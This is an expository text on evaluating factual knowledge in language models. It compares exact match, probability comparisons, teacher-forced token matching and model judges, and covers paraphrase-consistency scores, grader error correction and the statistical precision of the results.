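Exact match accepts a reply only if the whole reply, after clean-up such as removing punctuation, equals a listed answer, so "Lund." passes and "She was born in Lund." fails. This was tolerable when question-answering systems gave answers of a few words, but once models began to answer in sentences, exact match rejected too many correct answers.

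Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the effect on 12 systems. They used 301 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Two people marked the 1,490 different answers using a search engine, and a third settled the 202 on which they disagreed. The researchers also tried InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the reply.

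| System | Exact match | People | InstructGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% | 67.8% |
| EMDR², which looks up documents | 53.2% | 73.1% | 68.4% |

EMDR² was the best of the 12 systems by exact match, but InstructGPT with examples was the best by human judgment. The examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged accuracy by only four, so they mostly taught it to give short answers.

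The judge made a different mistake, ranking InstructGPT without examples first because that version wrote long, detailed answers and the judge accepted some false ones. People rejected 86 of its answers, 47 of which contained claims that no source supported. The judge accepted 30 of the 47, while BEM, a smaller model trained to compare answers, accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. In one long answer, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson as the winner of the 1975 Oscar for best actor, but he won in 1976. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human marking. Newer judges have weakened this conclusion, but the results are still a good argument against exact match.

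In a paraphrase test, "Dalia Merrow was born in ___" invites a one-word answer, while "Where was Dalia Merrow born?" invites a sentence. Under exact match, a model that knows every birthplace could therefore pass every fill-in-the-blank prompt and fail every question.

### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

A probability comparison avoids the problem of form, because the model doesn't write anything. The best-known example is the paraphrase score of CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced for testing knowledge editing. One of them is that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Most facts come with two paraphrases. After the edit, the tester looks up the probabilities of the new and old answers following each one:

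paraphrase score = share of paraphrases p for which P(new answer | p) > P(old answer | p)

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the MEMIT editor, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) use the same rule.

The rule ignores every other answer, which is how a model edited from Lund to Oslo can pass while answering "Malmö". The probabilities after a paraphrase might change like this:

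| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lund (old) | 30% | 1% |
| Oslo (new) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Malmö | 20% | 60% |

The edit succeeds by this measure, since 2% is more than 1%, but the model would say "Oslo" only about once in 50 attempts.

The CounterFact paper's results suggest that the true and false answers often both had low probabilities. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 24.7% of paraphrases, and the true answer's average lead was only five percentage points.

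The paper also reports the new answer's average lead after editing, which can rank editors differently than their success rates do. KE, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, succeeded on 75.4% of paraphrases, with an average lead of 14.6 points. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move succeeded on only 48.7%, but its average lead was 28.9 points.

A model can also score high on paraphrases by giving the new answer for every subject. With GPT-J, paraphrase scores were similar for ordinary fine-tuning (96.6%) and ROME, an editor that changes one layer's weights (99.1%). Other questions covered similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one. The old answer remained more probable than the new one on 78.9% of these questions after ROME's edits and on 10.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 83.0% in the unedited model.

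The comparison also depends on how common each answer's wording is. Janeiro and colleagues reduced this problem by using each answer's most likely paraphrase. Probabilities can reveal small changes that don't yet affect what a model writes, but a tester should at least require the new answer to be the most probable of all possible answers before counting the fact as learned.

### Token matching with the correct answer fed in

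Token matching checks whether the model would choose each token of the correct answer. The usual version gives the model part of that answer during the test, so its advantage in strictness over comparing two probabilities may be smaller than it seems.

The answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Suppose that each name is one token and that the model would have answered "Marie Curie".

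| Step | Text the model receives | Model's top choice | Correct token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Marie | Wilhelm | No |
| 2 | The question and "Wilhelm" | Conrad | Conrad | Yes |
| 3 | The question and "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen | Yes |

After each step, the grader replaces the model's choice with the correct token. The model scores two out of three, or 67%, on a question it would have answered wrongly, because it only had to recognise a famous name after seeing how it begins.

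Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it is a normal part of training. In a test, it prevents one wrong token from leading to others. It also ends the answer at the right place, because the grader stops after the correct answer's last token.

### From 96% to 38.5%

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how much this kind of grading had inflated the results of knowledge editing. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and edited models to correct their wrong answers to these questions. Each edit started from the original model, so earlier edits could not interfere.

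Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%. When the edited Llama 2 7B had to write its answers and a model judge graded them, six editors averaged 38.5%. The best editor, a form of fine-tuning called FT-M, reached 61.1%. GRACE, which keeps new facts in an added memory, reached 1.2%.

Success fell by more than 40 percentage points on both old and new questions, so the new questions were not the main reason for the fall. Averaged over three models, it fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an older editing test, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. On reworded QAEdit questions, it fell from 77.9% to 35.1%.

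The researchers identified four causes by changing one part of the test at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. The table below arranges their results so that each row adds one change to the row above.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add a task instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
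| Stop feeding in the correct tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Replace the share of matching tokens with a model judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Stop cutting the reply at the length of the correct answer | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

GRACE depended heavily on the question appearing exactly as it had during the edit. Adding an instruction before the question, which usually helps an unedited model, cut GRACE's score by more than half. This is close to pure surface matching, yet GRACE had scored 99.8% on the usual editing test.

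The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without the task instruction, feeding in the correct tokens mattered less and the length limit mattered more. FT-M's replies were correct 100% of the time when the grader cut them at the length of the right answer, but only 20.2% of the time when the model ended them itself. GRACE's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 30.1% with the same change.

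In these cases, the edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating Röntgen's full name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly answered "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Such replies fail the user, but it is less clear that the model lacks the knowledge, since a model that repeats Röntgen's name has evidently produced the right answer. The 38.5% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often an edited model gives a usable reply than of how often the edit stored the fact. A paraphrase test can measure both by grading the first answer and the whole reply separately and reporting both scores.

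Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, and average success fell to about 10%. A fact that passes a test immediately after its own edit may therefore be lost after later edits.

### What a model judge sees and decides

A model judge reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a label. Many researchers reuse or adapt the prompt from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA set of factual questions. The prompt's labels are correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its worked examples show that the judge should accept misspelled names and allow for rounding. If the reference is "120k", for example, "115k" passes but "113k" fails.

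*AA-Omniscience* (2025) adds a fourth label for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the reference is "24.8". Applied to Merrow's birthplace, the four labels would work like this:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the same information as the reference | She was born in Lund. |
| Partially correct | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | She was born in southern Sweden. |
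| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference | She was born in Malmö. |
| Not attempted | Gives no answer | I don't know where she was born. |

Judge prompts define their labels differently. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing the contents of documents in a model's weights, treats an incomplete answer as incorrect. The prompt in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) has a partial label, which covers both incomplete answers and answers with more detail than the reference. If the reference is "Lund", the answer "Lund, in the province of Scania" might therefore count as correct under the first prompt and partial under the second.

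A tester needs to settle these cases before grading. In a strict paraphrase test, only "correct" should earn credit, but the other labels can help explain a failure. Many partial answers to one phrasing suggest that it doesn't make clear what kind of answer is needed. If the model often doesn't attempt the passport question, it may be avoiding questions about personal documents, even if it knows the birthplace.

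For its search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses a model judge only for replies that fail exact match. This saves computation and prevents the judge from marking a reply wrong when it is identical to the reference.

### How well judges agree with people

The reference answer matters more than the size of the judge. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared judges that had to decide for themselves whether a reply was correct with judges that only had to match it to a reference. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

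π = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the share of replies on which two graders agree and E is the share expected by chance, given how often they use each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

On mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Qwen3 1.7B, a model hundreds of times smaller, scored 0.97 with the reference answer. Choosing the most probable of several given options, a method related to CounterFact's, scored only 0.07. Mathematics is hard for this method because the model can't work through the problem first.

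The researchers then tested questions answered in ordinary language, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, two difficult exams. When given a reference answer, recent models agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did. Without one, more than 80% of the errors strong judges made were accepting wrong answers.

These results cover only questions with one correct answer, which a paraphrase test should also use. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the judge would wrongly mark vague replies or lists of several answers, such as ten cities, as correct.

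Later checks on factual questions also found high agreement. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge agreed with human-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, while a rule-based grader that looked for listed aliases agreed on 83.8%. On another 60 replies, chosen because the two graders disagreed, the judge was right on 86.7% and the rule-based grader on 10.0%. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98.0% agreement on single-answer questions, based on 50 hand-marked replies from each model.

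### Where judges fail

A judge can reject correct answers when its reference is incomplete or out of date. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested this on 998 answers from older systems to trivia and search questions. People checked the facts behind 400 of them without seeing the references. About 30% of the answers that the original reference-based labels marked wrong were factually correct. For example, a judge rejected "Columbus", which is now correct, because the reference named Cleveland as Ohio's largest city.

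The researchers built a grader called FactForm, which accepts any answer that matches the reference and checks other answers using a note drawn from Wikipedia. The table compares its errors with those of some common graders. For graders that give partial scores, the figures are averages.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit denied to right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
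| Substring matching | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Yes-or-no judge with references | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

FactForm's advantage came from answers missing from the references. The yes-or-no judge was more accurate on answers that the original labels had accepted. A test with invented facts is closer to the second case, because the tester decides the answer and Wikipedia has no information about it. Retrieval is more useful for testing real facts whose answers have several names or change over time.

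Deliberately false facts can cause the opposite problem, where the judge ignores a complete reference because it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones and had 13 judges grade replies that matched either the original or the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would grade equally accurately with either reference.

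On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's judging accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance level, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The worst errors were rejections of replies that matched the false reference. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same questions and at most 2.8 on any set.

Better prompts helped only partly. A more direct instruction cut GPT-4o's loss on one set from 37.3 to 22.5 points, but asking it to reason first increased its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

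A tester who teaches a model that "Aetheris Studios" made *Resident Evil Village* should therefore check that the judge accepts this answer. Using exact match first would keep the judge from rejecting short replies that match the taught answer. The same problem may have affected Yang and colleagues' results on CounterFact, since its answers are false and their judge was GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't explain the similar fall on QAEdit, which uses real answers. Invented people such as Merrow should cause less trouble, because the judge has no prior information about them.

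Model judges can also give the same answer different grades, or decline to grade it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) graded each reply ten times with a high level of randomness and used disagreement between the grades to find confusing replies. In the FactForm study, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to grade 8% to 13% of answers under the ordinary judge prompts. Of the answers that earlier graders in that study marked "cannot judge", 79% to 89% were correct. Counting missing grades as failures would therefore penalise the tested model for the judge's uncertainty.

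### Checking a grader by hand

A single figure for agreement with people can hide a useless grader. If 95% of replies are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar warning. Testers should instead report two error rates:

- The false rejection rate, r, is the share of correct replies that the grader rejects.
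- The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong replies that it accepts.

If the model's true accuracy is θ, the grader will accept a share q of its replies:

q = (1 − r)θ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a corrected score:

θ = (q − a) / (1 − r − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for imperfect tests. In one of the paper's examples, a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct replies and wrongly accepts 30% of wrong ones. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

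To correct the scores for a phrasing, we must use the grader's error rates on that same phrasing. Suppose a model gets 80% of birthplaces right with both the direct question and the passport question. The grader accepts 5% of wrong replies to each question, but it rejects 3% of correct replies to the direct question and 12% of correct replies to the passport question.

| Score | Direct question | Passport question |
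|---|---|---|
| Raw | 78.6% | 71.4% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 84.1% | 75.9% |
| Corrected with each phrasing's own rates | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Using the average rates widens the false gap from 7.2 points to 8.2. Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this kind when comparing two models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, the same judge's value of 1 − r − a was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In the study's worst case, using the judge's error rates from one model for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Testers should therefore check each model separately too, at least until they know the rates are similar.

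A practical check has six steps:

1. Write the marking rules before looking at the replies. They should cover partial answers, refusals and correct answers followed by false claims.
2. For each phrasing, draw random samples from the replies that the grader accepted and from those it rejected. A sample from the whole set might contain very few rejections.
3. Have two people mark the replies without seeing the grader's decision or the name of the model, and a third settle disagreements. For invented or false facts, the markers need the reference answer.
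4. Weight the results to match the full set. Suppose a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 replies and people mark 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. They find 3 wrong replies among the accepted and 20 correct ones among the rejected. These stand for 21 and 60 replies in the full set, so the false rejection rate is 60/739, or 8.1%, and the false acceptance rate is 21/261, or 8.0%. Without weighting, the rates would appear to be 17.1% and 3.6%.
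5. Mark enough replies to make the rates useful. If people find no mistakes in 50 correct replies, the true false rejection rate could still be almost 6%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues needed about 200 marked replies to estimate accuracy to within a range of ten points in one example with a fairly poor judge. Grading more replies automatically cannot remove the uncertainty in the hand-marked sample.
6. For each phrasing, report the raw score, both error rates with their ranges of uncertainty, the number of replies marked by hand and the corrected score. Name the exact version of the judge and include its prompt, since either can change the grades.

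The correction estimates how many replies to a phrasing are correct, but it can't identify which ones. A test that requires every answer about a fact to be correct depends on the grade given to each reply. If false rejections are common, the tester should improve the grader or check the rejected replies by hand before combining the grades.

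## Combining answers into a score for each fact

After grading, the tester has a table with a row for each fact and a column for each phrasing. Different ways of turning this table into a single number can give very different results.

### Four scores from one table

This invented test asks for four people's birthplaces in five phrasings each. Wrong answers are in italics.

| Person and birthplace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correct answers | Matching pairs |
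|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalia Merrow, Lund | Lund | Lund | Lund | Lund | *Malmö* | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Tomas Vell, Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Ines Corrado, Turin | *Milan* | *Milan* | *Milan* | *Milan* | *Milan* | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Pavel Orsk, Brno | Brno | *Prague* | Brno | *Prague* | *Vienna* | 2 of 5 | 2 of 10 |

Let N be the number of facts and k the number of phrasings of each. For fact i, cᵢ is the number of correct answers, and sᵢ is the number of pairs of phrasings that got the same answer, right or wrong. Each fact has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so five phrasings make ten pairs.

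| Score | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Σ cᵢ / (N × k) | 11/20 = 55% |
| Consistency | Σ sᵢ / (N × k(k − 1)/2) | 28/40 = 70% |
| All-phrasings score | facts with cᵢ = k, divided by N | 1/4 = 25% |
| Any-phrasing score | facts with cᵢ ≥ 1, divided by N | 3/4 = 75% |

One tester could report that this model knows a quarter of the birthplaces and another that it knows three-quarters, without either making a mistake. Mean accuracy is never below the all-phrasings score or above the any-phrasing score. Consistency measures whether the answers agree, not whether they are correct, so Corrado's five wrong answers raise it as much as Vell's five right ones.

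Mean accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of its SimpleQA questions right in their original wording. Taking the most common grade across all wordings of each question gave 38.4%. Yet the two grades differed on 13.9% of the questions. About 4% went from correct to not correct and about 4% went the other way, so these changes nearly cancelled out. The other changes were between wrong answers and no answer.

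Some papers measure consistency by comparing grades instead of answers. "Prague" and "Vienna" would then match because both are wrong, and Orsk would have four matching pairs instead of two. On a set of mathematics problems in the same study, the chance that two wordings disagreed was 23% for the smallest Qwen3 model when the researchers compared grades, and 42% when they compared answers.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* instead measures the share of questions that a model answers the same way in every wording. That share averaged about 70% to 85% across models on multiple-choice tests. The invented model would score 50%, because only its answers about Vell and Corrado stay the same in every wording. *RoParQ* (2025) calculates the standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrases, averages it, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the average, so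 halving the average adds one point to the score.

### ParaRel and the strict score

The all-phrasings score comes from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations, to test whether models give the same answer to reworded prompts. For example, "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]" both link a television programme to its network.

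They built the collection in four stages:

1. They took one pattern per relation from LAMA, leaving out three relations that were poorly defined.
2. They added the patterns from Jiang and colleagues' automatic collection that were correct paraphrases.
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the answer of a known fact, and extracted more patterns by hand.
4. They wrote further paraphrases themselves.

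Two more experts then corrected the patterns and discarded any they could not agree on. As a final check, graduate students judged 156 pairs of supposed paraphrases and 61 control pairs from different relations. They agreed with the researchers on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. These figures are somewhat inflated because the students could reconsider any answer that differed from the researchers'.

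The consistency test used the 31 relations in which each subject has one correct answer. For each relation, a model chose only from the answers that are correct for some subject in the data, which is easier than choosing from its whole vocabulary. "Accuracy" in the results means accuracy on the original LAMA pattern alone, not the mean over all phrasings.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | All-phrasings score |
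|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

BERT-large answered at least one phrasing correctly for 65.7% of the facts, more than twice the share it answered correctly in every phrasing. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam but completed "is native to" with Madagascar. It also gave the same wrong answer, Microsoft, for the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in three different phrasings, which counts as perfect consistency.

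The rule in the last row of the table guesses by type, so it is perfectly consistent. It beat RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-base on the all-phrasings score, the strictest of the four, so a tester should compare a model's score with the rule's even on that measure.

Another experiment shows what can happen when a model is trained only for consistency. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base on three relations, penalizing it whenever two paraphrases gave different probabilities for the possible answers. They first combined this penalty with BERT's ordinary fill-in-the-blank training on the same patterns, then left out the ordinary training. The table shows the results on 25 other relations.

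| Version | Accuracy | Consistency | All-phrasings score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Consistency and ordinary training | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Consistency training only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Always the commonest answer | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

With consistency training alone, the model's answers were consistent far more often but right less often than the guessing rule. A tester should therefore not rely on consistency alone to judge whether a model has learned a fact.

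### Results from later models

Hagström and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with models newer than BERT and its relatives. They used their own cleaned-up version of ParaRel, which leaves out faulty entries such as a games console add-on listed as both Sony's and Nintendo's. LLaMA 65B reached 75% accuracy and an all-phrasings score of 43%, compared with 48% and 29% for BERT-large. Atlas, a model with only 330 million weights that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, did about as well as LLaMA 65B, with 80% and 42%.

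*Same Question, Different Answers* reports the same kinds of score for newer models that write their answers freely. The questions in SimpleQA are about obscure facts, and those in TruthfulQA are about popular misconceptions.

| Model and test | Original wording | Mean over wordings | All wordings | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SimpleQA | 9.1% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
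| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 52.3% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's all-phrasings score was less than a third of its mean accuracy, and GPT-4.1's was two-thirds. Newer models and models that reason before answering seem to lose less when the wording changes.

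The comparison is rough because the models were not all scored on the same questions. The number of TruthfulQA questions scored ranged from 226 to 419 across models, probably because the researchers accepted a grade only when at least three of four model judges agreed. They did not test GPT-5 or newer models, so current models may do considerably better.

### More phrasings, lower scores

Each extra phrasing gives the model another chance to fail, so adding phrasings can lower the all-phrasings score but never raise it. Suppose a model answers each phrasing correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The share of facts it gets right on all k phrasings is

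0.9ᵏ

which is 59% for five phrasings and 35% for ten. The model is the same in both cases.

Errors on different phrasings of a question are rarely independent, because a model that doesn't know a birthplace will tend to get every phrasing wrong. If each answer by GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA had an independent 37.4% chance of being right, it would get all five phrasings right for fewer than 1% of the questions. Its actual all-phrasings score was 25%.

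The table compares independent errors with two other cases. In the middle column, the grades of two phrasings of the same fact have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same. This calculation assumes that success rates vary between facts according to a beta distribution, a common choice. In the last column, the model gets each fact either entirely right or entirely wrong.

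| Phrasings per fact | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 78% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 74% | 90% |

With five phrasings, a mean accuracy of 90% is compatible with an all-phrasings score anywhere from 59% to 90%, and the score can fall below 59% if errors on different phrasings tend to fall on different facts.

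*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how Llama 2 70B's worst and best scores change with k, the number of wordings, using general requests instead of factual questions. The researchers had 11 wordings of each request and averaged the worst score over every possible selection of k wordings. The average worst score was 29.2 with one wording, 14.0 with five and 9.9 with ten. The average best score rose from 29.2 to 47.6 and then 54.1.

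The any-phrasing score rises with k for the same reason. A model that guesses independently on each phrasing, with a 20% chance of being right, will get at least one of five phrasings right for about 67% of the facts.

Scores based on different numbers of phrasings are therefore not comparable, and the problem can arise within a single test. ParaRel has 20 patterns for one relation and two for another, so its average combines a very strict requirement with a fairly mild one. Filtering can also change the number of phrasings. In a check on mathematics questions, *Same Question, Different Answers* used a second model judge to remove doubtful paraphrases, which reduced the average number per question from 8.4 to 4.4. The smaller number alone would tend to raise an all-phrasings score, even if every paraphrase removed had been a good one.

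A tester with more phrasings than another study can calculate what the score would have been with fewer. If a model got c of k phrasings right, the chance that m phrasings picked at random from them are all correct is

C(c, m) / C(k, m)

where C(c, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from c. A fact with nine correct answers out of ten counts as a failure at k = 10. At m = 5 it counts as half a pass, since half of the possible sets of five leave out the wrong answer. To make this possible, a paper only needs to report how many facts had no correct answers, how many had one, and so on up to k.

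Matching k is not enough if one set of phrasings is more varied than the other. BERT-large gave the same answer to two ParaRel patterns 78.7% of the time when they differed only in details such as tense or word order, compared with 61.1% for all pairs.

### How grading errors build up

A grader that seems accurate on single answers can do serious damage to an all-phrasings score. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, at random. A model that knows a fact perfectly and answers all five phrasings correctly will still fail with probability

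1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With ten phrasings, the figure is 40%. A judge that rejects 20% of correct answers, about as many as the yes-or-no judge did in the FactForm study, would fail 67% of perfectly known facts with five phrasings.

If the grader's false acceptances are independent, they have almost no effect on unknown facts, because the grader would have to accept all five wrong answers. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, this would happen for about one unknown fact in three million. False acceptances matter more for a fact with only one wrong answer, which would pass about 4% of the time.

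But a model often repeats its answer across phrasings, so a grader that misjudges the answer once repeats the mistake. If the model answers "Ukraine" to all five phrasings and the grader finds the alias "UK" in it each time, the fact passes. The table shows both cases for a grader with 5% errors of each kind and a model that gets either all five answers right or all five wrong.

| Score and error | Independent mistakes | Mistakes that recur on all five |
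|---|---|---|
| All-phrasings: known facts that fail | 23% | 5% |
| All-phrasings: unknown facts that pass | 0.00003% | 5% |
| Any-phrasing: known facts that fail | 0.00003% | 5% |
| Any-phrasing: unknown facts that pass | 23% | 5% |

Scattered false rejections and repeated false acceptances matter most for an all-phrasings score. To fail no more than 5% of known facts at k = 5, the false rejection rate can be at most about 1%. Few automatic graders are that good, but the tester can get most of the benefit of a better grader by checking a small part of the results by hand. The tester should start with facts that have only one rejected answer, because one grading error is enough to change their result. Checking one accepted answer for each fact that passed would catch many of the repeated false acceptances.

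### What five correct answers prove

Even with a perfect grader, five correct answers say little about how the model would do on other phrasings of the same fact. Imagine a large pool of acceptable phrasings, from which the tester draws five at random. If the model fails on a share f of the pool, it will pass all five with probability (1 − f)⁵. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

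f = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

A model that fails on almost half of all phrasings could therefore pass the test without extraordinary luck. More phrasings reduce the bound slowly.

| Correct answers in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The calculation is valid only for phrasings drawn at random from a defined pool, such as all the accepted paraphrases from a particular generator. Testers usually choose phrasings by hand, in which case the bound doesn't apply. Five carefully chosen, very different questions might be more informative than five random ones, but there is no formula for how much more.

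The bound also applies to each fact separately. With many facts, a tester can learn more by retesting each fact that passed the first five phrasings with one new phrasing, drawn at random for that fact. If 97 of 100 such facts pass again, their average failure rate is probably around 3%, although an individual fact could still have a much higher one.

### Asking the same question more than once

A model that samples its words at random according to their probabilities can answer the same question differently each time. Under an all-phrasings rule, one unlucky choice fails the whole fact. Some researchers avoid this by always taking the most probable token, as *Same Question, Different Answers* does. This makes the results easier to repeat, but a model that barely favours "Lund" over "Malmö" then looks just as reliable as one that gives "Lund" a probability of 99%.

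Calderon and colleagues ask each question eight times, using the model's ordinary probabilities, and give the question a grade:

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A question's grade is the fraction of its answers that are correct, leaving out answers that are only partly correct or that the grader can't assess. For example, three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four excluded answers give a grade of 0.75. A question passes if its grade is above 0.5, and the model counts as knowing a fact only if every question about it passes.

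The threshold makes a large difference. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of five phrasings, with independent errors, gets all five right 59% of the time if it answers each phrasing once. If it answers each phrasing eight times and the pass mark is more than half, it passes all five 97.5% of the time. The model then only has to be usually right on every phrasing, rather than right every time. A developer who needs reliable answers from a single attempt might prefer a higher threshold. Calderon and colleagues tried five other thresholds, up to 0.99, and found that the proportions changed but their main conclusions held.

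They chose eight answers because the overall share of questions that passed then varied by no more than about half a percentage point when they resampled the answers. The average over 2,150 facts is therefore precise, but the result for any one fact is less so. For example, a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time will pass only 59% of the time.

Repeating questions also has limited value for estimating mean accuracy. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repetition can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Miller also advises against making the model's answers less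 random just to get a steadier score, since this changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the differences between questions.

### How precise the scores are

A test with 200 facts and five phrasings gives 1,000 answers, but they contain much less information than 1,000 answers about separate facts. If ρ is the correlation between the grades of two phrasings of the same fact, the effective number of answers for mean accuracy is

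Nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 3.4, or about 294. At a mean accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is then ±4.6 points. A tester who treated all 1,000 answers as independent would report ±2.5 points.

Adding facts improves the precision of the average much more than adding phrasings does. Ten phrasings per fact would double the work but raise the effective sample size only from 294 to about 313, while 400 facts with five phrasings each would raise it to 588. Extra phrasings are still useful for finding out whether the model can handle different wordings.

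Miller measured this problem on real tests by calculating clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The test most like a paraphrase test had 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. That ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. Paraphrases in one language are more alike than translations, so their correlation may well be higher.

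A simple way to get a margin of error for any of the four scores is to resample the facts:

1. Draw 200 facts at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and keep all five answers for each fact drawn.
2. Calculate the score for this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual answers instead of whole facts would break up the paraphrase sets. The range for mean accuracy would be too narrow, and the all-phrasings score would be meaningless.

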